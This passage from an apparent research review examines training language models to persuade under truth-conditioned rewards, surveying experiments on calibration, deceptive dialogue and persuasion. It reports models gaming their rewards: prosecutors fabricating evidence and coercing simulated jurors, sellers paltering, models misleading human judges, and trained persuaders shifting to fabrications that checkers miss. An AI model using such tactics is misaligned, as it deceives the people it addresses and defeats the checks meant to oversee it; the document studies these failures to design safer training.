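The odds are p / (1 − p), and the strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When α and β are both 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. A lower α means the listener underweights its earlier belief, and a lower β means it underreacts to evidence. Another equation, for a conservative listener, sets the new belief to a weighted average of the old belief and the one Bayes' rule would give.

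Suppose a listener starts at 0.4 and hears evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true:

| Listener | Final credence |
|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.67 |
| Conservative, moves halfway | 0.53 |
| Underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) | 0.54 |
| Overreacts to evidence (β = 2) | 0.86 |
| Neglects its earlier belief (α = 0.5) | 0.71 |

These differences affect how honestly a persuader presents its evidence, because even a proper scoring rule rewards exaggeration to listeners who update too little and understatement to listeners who overreact. A persuader trained on only one kind of listener could therefore learn a habit of exaggeration or understatement that misleads the others.

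Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow such equations when prompted, but small ones couldn't reliably. They trained three small models on evidence from Old Bailey trials, rewarding them for matching the credence the equation gave. This reduced the average error by about a quarter on settings outside the training range.

Cheng and colleagues then trained persuaders on a mixture of listeners and compared them with persuaders trained only on listeners that followed Bayes' rule. Averaged over several kinds of listener, training on the mixture increased the belief shift by about 12% for two of the three persuaders and by 2.5% for the other. They also estimated realistic settings for Grether's model from the verdicts in 446 historical court sessions. For simulated listeners with these settings, training on the mixture raised the average shift from 0.26 to 0.44 for one persuader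 and from 0.20 to 0.34 for another, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.39 for the third. Training on varied listeners seems to help, but both tests used simulated listeners, and the persuaders earned their reward for securing convictions whether or not the accused was guilty.

### What the listener already knows

A prompt can tell a model to play someone who is unsure about a claim, but it doesn't erase what the model knows. Moore found signs of this when a persuader argued for and against the same proposition. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the listener's belief rose from 0.01 to 0.93 when the persuader argued in favour, but stayed at 0.99 when the persuader argued against. The proposition has no agreed answer, so the listener was probably returning to the model's own opinion.

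When a listener already has the answers to factual claims, a persuader can earn reward for doing very little. Suppose the listener's belief in a claim starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 when the persuader argues for a true claim, and stays at 0.5 when it argues for a false one. Under the signed shift, a persuader that argues for every claim without checking any earns 0.4 on each true claim and loses nothing on the false ones. Even on a balanced set of claims, which was supposed to prevent this shortcut, the persuader earns half of what a perfect one would. It would also appear to favour the truth, although the difference between true and false claims comes from the listener.

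If the same listener shares a popular misconception, a good argument against the misconception may barely change its belief and so receive almost no reward. The persuader would then get the least useful training on the errors that people most need help with.

A listener with no knowledge of the subject can't distinguish a correct explanation of how water carries sound from invented physics. So when the persuader supports the right side, a confident assertion may earn as much reward as a sound argument.

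The best listener would know enough to judge the argument without already knowing the conclusion. Resolved forecasts make this nearly possible, because a model whose training data end before an event can have plenty of background knowledge without knowing what happened. For other claims, designers could question the model directly, without giving it a persona, and discard the claims it answers confidently. They could also measure how far a bare assertion moves the listener and reward the persuader only for movement beyond that.

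## Experiments that reward a model for both a correct answer and a convinced listener

Hiding the answer from the listener is another way to keep the listener's knowledge from deciding the reward. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models this way to answer trivia questions so that a listener would believe their right answers and doubt their wrong ones. *LACIE* and several later experiments use both the correct answer and a listener's reaction in training. They are the closest existing work to truth-conditioned training, though most lack either a multi-turn conversation or a listener with a belief to change.

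### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with an answer key. They instructed Mistral-7B, a small open model, to reply in one or two sentences that reflected how confident it was and why, and collected ten different replies to each question. A program then checked each reply's answer against the key.

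A second copy of Mistral-7B played the listener. The researchers instructed it to pretend that it knew nothing about the world and to accept any reply that sounded confident. It still tended to accept answers that it would have given itself, so the researchers replaced the answer in each reply with a placeholder. For example, the listener might read that the speaker was completely sure who wrote *Paradise Lost*, without seeing the name. The listener gave each reply a probability of acceptance, and replies with a probability above the median of 0.66 counted as accepted.

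The researchers then ranked the replies to each question:

1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. right but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

The researchers built 13,785 pairs of a better and a worse reply from this ranking. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. All the replies were generated before training, so the model never tried new ones on the listener as it learned.

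The ranking places a wrong answer in a doubtful tone as high as a right answer in a confident tone, so a model could reach the top rank on every question by giving obviously wrong answers and sounding unsure of them. A truth-conditioned reward doesn't have this problem, because the designers choose the claim before the conversation starts.

The trained models don't seem to have exploited the loophole. After training, Mistral-7B was right 60% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 59% before. But it declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from less than 1%, although none of the replies in the training data had declined. The untrained model had answered only 33% of the declined questions correctly, compared with 62% of the rest, so the trained model mostly declined questions it was likely to get wrong.

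The researchers trained three base models and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The table shows how often the listener was more likely to accept a randomly chosen right answer than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correctness alone | Trained with LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
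| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The untrained models sounded almost as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. Training on correctness alone helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from including the listener in the reward.

Five people then played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected answers suggested by a teammate. The suggestions came from Mistral-7B before and after training. On questions that the players could not answer themselves, they accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained model and 17 from the trained one, a fall of 47%. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 31 and 30. The fall in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant, but some of it probably came from replies that gave no answer, which players had no reason to accept. Five players are also too few to show how people in general would respond.

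LACIE mainly trains how confident a model sounds. Untrained models often backed up their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema, and the listener had no way to tell these from real evidence. The trained model added more details. It could also be rude, and used the word "Duh" when explaining its correct answer that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December. Each reply was a single message to a listener with no opinion of its own, so the model got no practice at answering objections or changing anyone's mind.

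Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, replaced the listener's yes or no with a forecast. Their model, Llama 2 7B, wrote a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the reader's final belief. It didn't subtract a score for the initial belief, but the reader was meant to rely entirely on the paragraph, so there was little to subtract.

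Before reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on each subject and had another model merge them into one that stated claims more confidently the more often they appeared. They then trained Llama 2 on these merged paragraphs.

During reinforcement learning, two small models read each paragraph. One listed the possible answers in it, and the other gave each answer a probability separately. These probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, so a paragraph could have earned more reward by making several incompatible answers all look likely. To discourage this, Band and colleagues penalised any total other than 1.

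Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained on correctness alone, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Their accuracy was similar or better. The improvement also held for human readers, although only the small models had supplied the reward. This is encouraging for using proxy judges, but a model can imitate someone reading off a stated probability much more easily than someone deciding whether to give up a belief. The human readers were also told to ignore what they already knew, so the test doesn't show how the paragraphs would affect people who disagreed with them.

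### Adding the listener's verdict to a score for correctness

A model can also receive separate rewards for being right and for convincing a listener. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model that reads both images and text in this way. The model looked at two computer-generated images, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which one people preferred. The labels came from human choices, so they were independent of the model, but they recorded taste rather than fact.

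The listener was a frozen copy of the original model. It read the reasoning without the final answer and gave a probability p that the correct image was the preferred one. The reward was

r = f + 0.5a + 0.5 max(0, p − 0.5)

Here f is 1 if the reply has the right format, and a is 1 if the model picked the correct image. If the model picks correctly and its reasoning leaves the listener at 0.8, it earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 1.65. If the same reasoning leads to the wrong pick, it still earns 1.15.

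The last term is half the clipped shift for a listener that starts at 0.5, so it too encourages an unsure model to bluff.

On images from older generators, like those in the training data, the listener reward raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4%. On images from newer generators, it raised accuracy from 72% to 76%, more than sampling error would explain. The test on newer images used 5,139 pairs on which human voters had largely agreed, so it is weaker evidence about close calls.

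Gambashidze and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with a fixed sentence stating that they had finished thinking. Accuracy fell from 76% to 70% for the model trained with the listener, but barely changed for the other model (72% with reasoning and 73% without). The listener reward had apparently made the model rely on its own reasoning. A persuader should also rely on its reasoning, because an argument that didn't affect its judgement is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. But the improvement was limited, as another model judged that the answer contradicted the reasoning in 8.3% of cases, down from 10.1%.

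One frozen listener may also have quirks that other listeners don't share. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used three different models as listeners. A speaker model worked through a logic problem, and a program cut off its reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines. Each listener continued from each cut and gave its own answer. The speaker earned a point, up to nine, each time a listener reached the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Unlike the verifier in a prover-verifier game, the listeners didn't learn during training.

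Sivakumaran and colleagues wanted the speaker's reasoning to show faithfully how it had reached its answer. To test this, they added a hint to the question and, when the hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Training on listener agreement alone raised the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint by about 4 percentage points on average, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 for Phi-4, the two speaker models.

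Rewarding correct answers as well as agreement worked badly. During training of Qwen3-14B, agreement rose slowly and correctness hardly rose at all. The trained model was on average less accurate than the untrained model and less likely to mention the hint. The reward weights may partly explain this. Under the published formula, a correct answer earned three points and full agreement earned nine, so a speaker could score higher by leading every listener to the same wrong answer than by being right but hard to follow.

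Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore trained the two goals separately. They first used reinforcement learning to reward agreement, then trained the model on correct answers while ignoring the reasoning. Compared with the untrained model, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 1.8 points and the share of cases in which it mentioned the hint by 2.5 points. Using one randomly chosen listener each time instead of all three removed most of the gains on the two test sets where they tried it. Using three copies of the speaker as listeners kept the gain in accuracy but lost most of the gain in faithfulness. These results support training a persuader against several different models, although the listeners here were solving a problem, not defending beliefs.

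Separating the goals wouldn't work as well for a persuader. Training only the final answer could correct the persuader's conclusion but leave it with an argument for something else, and the argument is what changes the listener's mind. The signed shift instead addresses the conflict by always reducing the persuader's reward for convincing someone of a falsehood, however clear its reasoning. None of these experiments tested whether this would prevent the stalled learning that Sivakumaran and colleagues saw.

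### Measuring how far a listener ends up from the facts

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, came closest to training with the signed shift in a real conversation. In their main training task, a model played a seller trying to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The seller knew whether the house was big, whether it had a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood was quiet. Another model played the buyer, and the conversation could last ten turns. A language model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature, and the researchers calculated

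belief misalignment = (D₁ − D₀) / n

D₀ and D₁ are the buyer's total distance from the facts before and after the conversation, and n is the number of turns the seller took. For a single claim, the distance is |y − p|, where y is the truth label and p is the buyer's credence. The change in this distance over the conversation is the negative of the signed shift, so rewarding a seller for low misalignment rewards it for moving the buyer toward the truth.

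In one example, the buyer began by assuming that the house had all five features, when it had only three. The seller corrected both errors in three turns, for a score of −2/3. But because the score is divided by the number of turns, a seller that misleads the buyer could reduce its penalty by talking for longer. Misleading the buyer about two features scores 1 if it takes two turns and only 0.2 if it takes ten.

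Because the score depends on the listener's final beliefs, it can detect paltering. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a shopper asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent praises its responsive panel and smooth workflow without answering. By the end, the shopper is wrong about three of the laptop's five features, although measures of deceptive statements detected none.

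Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction, and 0.61 with the number of false statements. With so few conversations, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be chance.

The researchers then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the house task in several ways. Task reward measures how well the seller did at its job.

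| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version of Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained on both task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 77.6%, from 0.49 to 0.11, but task reward fell by about a quarter. Some loss is expected, because an honest seller will put off buyers who wouldn't want the house. Imitating filtered dialogues halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward, so it would be worth trying before reinforcement learning, which is more complicated.

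The 77.6% figure is hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. They report that the original scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5 in this task. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a buyer whose beliefs didn't change would score about 0.67. The ordinary model, at 0.49, would then already have left buyers somewhat closer to the facts, and training would have made it much more informative. That would still be a useful result, but it is different from removing three-quarters of a model's deception.

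The effect of instructions also casts some doubt on the measure. A larger Llama chat model had a misalignment of 0.47 when told to lie about the house and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when told to be truthful. Alternatively, the estimates of the buyer's beliefs may have been unreliable. If so, training a model to improve the score could partly teach it to influence the estimates.

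Even if the measure works well, this training mostly tests whether a seller will pass on facts it has been given. The seller could see the labels, the facts were invented for the game, and the buyer had little reason to doubt them. The seller never had to work out what was true or find an argument for something the buyer resisted. The direction of the effect is still encouraging, because when Wei and colleagues trained persuaders only to shift belief, the larger one's fabrications more than doubled in a similar house-selling test.

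### The missing experiment

Research on health misinformation has included listeners who resist correction. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained a model to decide at each turn whether to ask the user a question or give a final correction. GPT-4o-mini simulated users who differed in how well they understood health information and how firmly they held the false belief. A strong believer might need several questions before a correction could work.

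Another model rated how well the reply suited the user, how clearly it explained the evidence and how useful its advice was, and each further question brought a larger penalty. The reward didn't measure whether the user changed their mind. With Llama 3.1 8B on the main test set, the trained policy scored 0.72 for quality, compared with 0.71 for a fixed schedule of questions, and took 3.6 turns instead of 5.

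Accuracy wasn't part of the reward either, and results on it were mixed. On one of the other test sets, the trained policy had a lower factual error rate than the fixed schedule with Llama (8% versus 13%), but a much higher one with Gemma (14% versus 1%). The users' starting beliefs were all false, so the model also had no chance to learn when to support a claim.

No published study appears to have trained a persuader over several turns by rewarding it for moving people's beliefs toward labelled facts. The experiments by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues and Band and colleagues used labels and human tests, but only one message per conversation. Liu and colleagues and Han and colleagues trained persuaders on belief changes over several turns, but with simulated listeners and no labels.

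The closest work with human audiences is probably by Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave models extra training, partly with a reward model, to make them more persuasive about politics. When the extra training made models more persuasive, it also tended to make their claims less accurate. A truth-conditioned reward is meant to prevent that trade-off, but they trained models only for persuasion, so their results can't show whether adding truth labels would prevent it.

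## How training exploits weaknesses in the judge

A truth label determines which direction of belief change earns reward, but a proxy judge's beliefs can move in that direction for bad reasons. Training can therefore increase the judge's shift toward the truth even when the evidence doesn't justify that shift. This is a form of Goodhart pressure, in which training raises a measure without serving its goal.

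### Why the truth condition doesn't remove the pressure

Suppose a claim is true, and an honest case for it moves the judge from 0.50 to 0.75. Adding a citation to a study that doesn't exist moves the judge another 0.10. Both versions pass the label check because both move the judge toward the truth, so the signed shift gives the honest version a reward of 0.25 and the dishonest one a reward of 0.35. In a group of four conversations with two of each, the average reward is 0.30, so the update makes the fabricated citation more likely and the honest version less likely.

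Small advantages like this compound. If each update multiplied the odds of fabricating evidence by 1.05, a persuader that did so in 2% of its conversations at the start would do so in about 73% after 100 updates. Designers who read ten of the early conversations would probably have seen no fabricated evidence.

Honest argument can also shift the judge only so far, because there is only so much true evidence for any claim. The model can keep inventing evidence, so the longer training continues, the more of the remaining gains are likely to come from invented evidence.

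A hidden label reduces the incentive to fabricate a citation when the persuader is unsure, but it protects least when the persuader is surest that it is right. If the persuader gives the claim it is defending a probability q of being true, the fabricated citation adds 0.10(2q − 1) to the expected signed shift, which is 0.06 when q is 0.8 and zero when q is 0.5. The Brier rule reduces the incentive further. When q is 0.8, leaving the judge at 0.75 or at 0.85 earns the same expected reward, so the citation adds nothing. If the persuader is certain the claim is true, the citation still adds 0.04.

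### How large a penalty has to be

Designers can add a checker that looks for fabrications and subtract a penalty from the reward for each one it finds. If the checker catches a fabrication with probability d and the penalty is c, the fabricated citation costs dc on average and gains 0.10. It stops being worthwhile only if

c > 0.10 / d

The checker will also flag some true citations by mistake. The last column of this table gives the average reward lost per true citation if the checker flags 5% of them and the penalty is at its minimum.

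| Chance of catching a fabrication | Minimum penalty | Average cost of a true citation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.050 |

In the last row, a true citation that moves the judge by 0.03 loses more reward than it gains, so the persuader scores higher without it. A heavy penalty can't fully make up for a weak checker, because it also trains the persuader to stop citing real evidence.

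The chance of detection also changes during training. Suppose the checker catches 90% of invented statistics but only 5% of invented anecdotes, and either kind of fabrication moves the judge by 0.10. If the penalty for getting caught is 0.20, the expected penalty is 0.18 for a statistic and 0.01 for an anecdote, so training will remove the statistics and keep the anecdotes. The checker will then find far fewer fabrications, even if the persuader invents as much as before.

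### A prosecutor rewarded only for belief change

Fabrications rose sixfold in the courtroom games of Wei and colleagues, where the reward had no truth label and no penalty. This shows how strongly such a reward can push a model to fabricate.

The prosecutor fabricated evidence even though its prompt asked it to be honest about what it presented. A claim counted as a fabrication only if it introduced a specific new fact, such as a named witness, an object, a document or a date, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. Unjustified conclusions didn't count. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house, although all the trials in the collection date from 1913 or earlier.

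The juror was easy to fool with fabricated evidence because its instructions warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but added that the evidence revealed "is always true". Fabrication might have earned much less reward if the juror could have checked claims against the case file.

Prosecutors fabricated more often when they were trained against a juror that was harder to persuade. After 100 training steps, those trained against a neutral juror fabricated in 73% of games, and those trained against a stubborn juror did so in nearly all games. The stubborn juror was instructed to discount vague or rhetorical arguments and to require specific, corroborated proof. A prosecutor with a weak case can most easily meet that demand by inventing the proof. A sceptical judge therefore offers little protection against fabrication unless it can also check the claims it hears.

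Training also increased what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion, or telling the juror what to believe. In the case of the stolen bag, the prosecutor said that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%. The juror's belief reading was also a stated probability, so a prosecutor might raise it just by suggesting a number. In an analysis of 8,800 transcripts that adjusted for the case, the model and the type of prompt, belief coercion was among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final reading. This correlation doesn't show that the suggestion itself moved the juror.

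The prosecutors didn't always recognise their own fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true according to the record. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications became more blatant. But later models were worse at recognising the falsehoods in any given set of claims. All the models did worse when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked outside it. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably error rather than deliberate deception.

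A human check of 30 transcripts supports the automated count, though the sample is small. Reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditing model's verdicts about misaligned strategies, the term Wei and colleagues use for 11 dishonest or coercive methods. They reviewed the model's verdicts instead of making their own from scratch, which tends to increase agreement. The sample also left out the prosecutors trained on belief change alone, which fabricated the most.

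A truth label would have changed the prosecutor's incentives, so the sixfold rise can't be used to estimate what truth-conditioned training would do. If half the accused were innocent and the prosecutor couldn't tell which, it would gain nothing on average under the signed shift by inventing evidence. If it could tell, it would still gain by inventing evidence against the guilty. Researchers could test this without reliable verdicts from old trials, because the house-selling and nutrition settings Wei and colleagues used for testing already include claims known to be true or false.

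### Which remedies lasted

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor more clearly what to avoid, using a longer prompt that defined 31 permitted strategies and the 11 forbidden ones. They then also trained some models on 614 transcripts in which the auditor found no forbidden strategy. These transcripts came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. Finally, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy the auditor found in a game.

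| Remedy | Measured | Fall in misaligned strategies per game, 4-billion-parameter model | Same, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Longer prompt and the model's own clean transcripts | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Longer prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
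| Longer prompt and penalty | After 200 training steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Longer prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts and penalty | After 200 training steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The improvements in the first three rows largely disappeared once the models trained on belief change alone. The prosecutors' written reasoning showed that they could still identify the forbidden strategies, but they used them in their arguments anyway. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini kept some of their advantage. The instruction to be accurate worked very well for GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments, but that model had no further training that rewarded it for persuading people. An instruction may work much less well once a model is trained on a reward that conflicts with it.

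The penalty had a lasting effect because it changed the reward, but it also limited how persuasive the models became. With the longer prompt and the penalty, the average belief shift grew by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger. Training on belief change alone, with the basic prompt, had raised it by about 76% and 132%. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts raised the gains under the penalty to 31.0% and 48.5%. The models seem to have learned honest methods from these clean transcripts that they would have been slow to discover on their own. The resulting balance between persuasion and honesty was comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, both much more capable models.

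Some of the lost persuasiveness depended on invented evidence and was not worth keeping. The amount is unknown because the experiment included no estimate of how far an honest prosecutor should have moved the juror.

The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, the category that includes fabrication. This may be partly because the auditor recorded only whether each strategy appeared in a game, so a prosecutor that lost 0.3 for inventing one exhibit could invent five more with no further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove this loophole, but it would depend more heavily on an accurate count.

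The auditor model both imposed the penalty during training and measured the fall afterwards, so some of that fall could reflect strategies it no longer detected. The human check makes a large error of this kind less likely, because half of the models it sampled were trained with the penalty.

Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor models to judge whether claims matched the record while still training them to persuade. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Training with the penalty, by contrast, reduced misconduct but did little to improve detection. If a persuader isn't rewarded for honesty, teaching it to recognise dishonesty is unlikely to change how it argues.

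### The same pressure with a different audience

The effect depends on who is judging. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each task had a factual source: a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated listeners, who chose the message they preferred from each competing pair. The models then trained on the winning messages. In a second version, they also learned to predict the listeners' comments. Like the truth-conditioned scheme, the experiment used a simulated audience, but it rewarded preference instead of belief change and had no truth labels.

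El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to look for misconduct. These are the percentages of messages in which it found a problem:

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
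| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

In the study, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts to about 49 in a test with 1,024 news articles. One of those posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the toll in the article was at least 78. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15.

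Such low rates are hard to measure. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 20 examples of each problem, half of which it had flagged, and mostly agreed with it. But ten unflagged examples are too few to tell whether GPT-4o wrongly flags one honest message in a hundred, which would account for much of a 1% or 2% rate.

Training Llama for an audience's approval reduced disinformation in its social media posts by 14.7% with one method and 28.9% with the other. Listeners still preferred the trained model's posts, so training evidently made them more appealing in other ways. Training for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, and the outcome seems to depend on which improvements a particular model learns most easily.

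El and Zou repeated the experiment with listeners defined by age, income and similar facts instead of written biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections rose again, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of four cases. The same model simulated the listeners in both versions, so changing only the description of a proxy judge can alter which dishonest habits it rewards.

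El and Zou tested one of the trained models, a Llama, on people. Participants who saw pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is very close to its advantage with simulated buyers. So what a model learns from a proxy judge can also work on humans. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so misrepresentation can't explain much of that advantage. Most of the gain seems to have come from legitimate improvements or from tricks that the check didn't cover.

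### When people are the judges

Training can also exploit weaknesses in human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that human approval can rise faster than correctness. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. The reward for answers came from a model trained on human judgements, and the reward for programs came from passing the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

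Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three versions of the experiment but hardly improved correctness. For the passages, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models fabricated quotations both before and after training, but evaluators found the later ones more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought to try.

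The results for the passages have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model in training was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. When they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased while correctness fell. They repeated only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that the programming experiment had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but didn't rerun it.

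The study by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, but better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the judge has enough information to be right. A model rewarded for persuasion only when it moves people toward the truth would be in a similar position if its judge couldn't check citations. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. That supports using truth labels, although these models weren't rewarded for convincing anyone.

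In the largest study of people, by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British participants discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. For each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected one. This optimizes for persuasion much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because selecting a reply doesn't change the persuader's weights. With two open models, it still increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

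By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion didn't clearly change.

Prompts had a larger effect. Asking a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply asking it to be persuasive. But with this prompt, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. In an average condition, 16% of claims were inaccurate, about half the share in the most persuasive conditions.

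Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the prompts at random, so the request for facts caused both the extra persuasion and the extra errors, but this doesn't show that the errors caused the persuasion. The more persuasive models also made many more claims, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that the inaccurate ones made the models more persuasive. The errors may occur because models that produce many claims run out of facts they can state reliably.

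They also told one model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than when given the ordinary request for facts, and may have been slightly less so. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a strong test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive.

If errors are mostly a by-product of making many claims, penalizing them might make a persuader only slightly less persuasive. The courtroom results look less hopeful, perhaps because the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence. Once it had used the whole list, it could add evidence only by inventing it. A persuader discussing a well-documented subject can nearly always find another true fact. The incentive to fabricate is probably strongest for claims that are true but have little available evidence.

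### True beliefs held for bad reasons

Even if truth-conditioned training always moved people toward the truth, a true belief held for bad reasons might be worth little. Someone who accepts a true claim because of an invented study may abandon the claim when they learn the study doesn't exist, and may then distrust the honest evidence too. They may also use the study to reach a false conclusion about something else. The reward wouldn't reflect either problem because the program measures belief as soon as the conversation ends.

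*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, makes the broader objection that once highly persuasive but unreliable AI arguments are common, people have less justification for believing anything because of an argument. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. It is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

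Persuasive asymmetry roughly measures the problem. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers succeeded about twice as often with true answers as with false ones, so being convinced by one of them would justify raising one's confidence from 50% to about 66%. GPT-5 had a much smaller advantage with true answers, so being convinced by it would justify an increase to only about 55%. If a persuader rarely succeeded with false claims, being convinced by it would be good evidence even for a listener who couldn't follow the explanation.

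Truth-conditioned training could therefore answer part of the objection if it worked. True beliefs are also useful whatever their source, since a person who believes a correct flood warning for a bad reason still leaves in time. But a fabricated citation is still harmful when the conclusion is trustworthy, and a persuader that learned to fabricate evidence for true claims might also fabricate it when it was mistaken.

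A better reply is that the reward can score the reasons as well as the belief change. Crediting each turn separately, as Liu and colleagues do, doesn't achieve this, because an invented fact that moved the listener would earn its reward immediately. The program has to examine the argument itself and, for example, subtract a penalty for each unsupported claim.

Another option is to give no reward for a conversation in which the checker finds a fabrication. In the earlier example, the fabricated version would then earn an average of 0.35 multiplied by its chance of escaping detection, so the honest version would earn more if the checker caught more than about 29% of fabrications. That is fairly easy, but only because the honest case was already strong. If honest evidence moved the judge by just 0.05 and fabrication added 0.30, the checker would have to catch more than about 86%.

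Scoring the model's reasons also fails to penalize paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, if the checker looks only for false ones. Designers could ask the checker whether each true statement really supports the conclusion, but that is harder to judge and adds another measure that training can exploit. An opposing debater rewarded for exposing bad arguments might catch more of them than a fixed checker.

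## Adding an opposing persuader and training the judge

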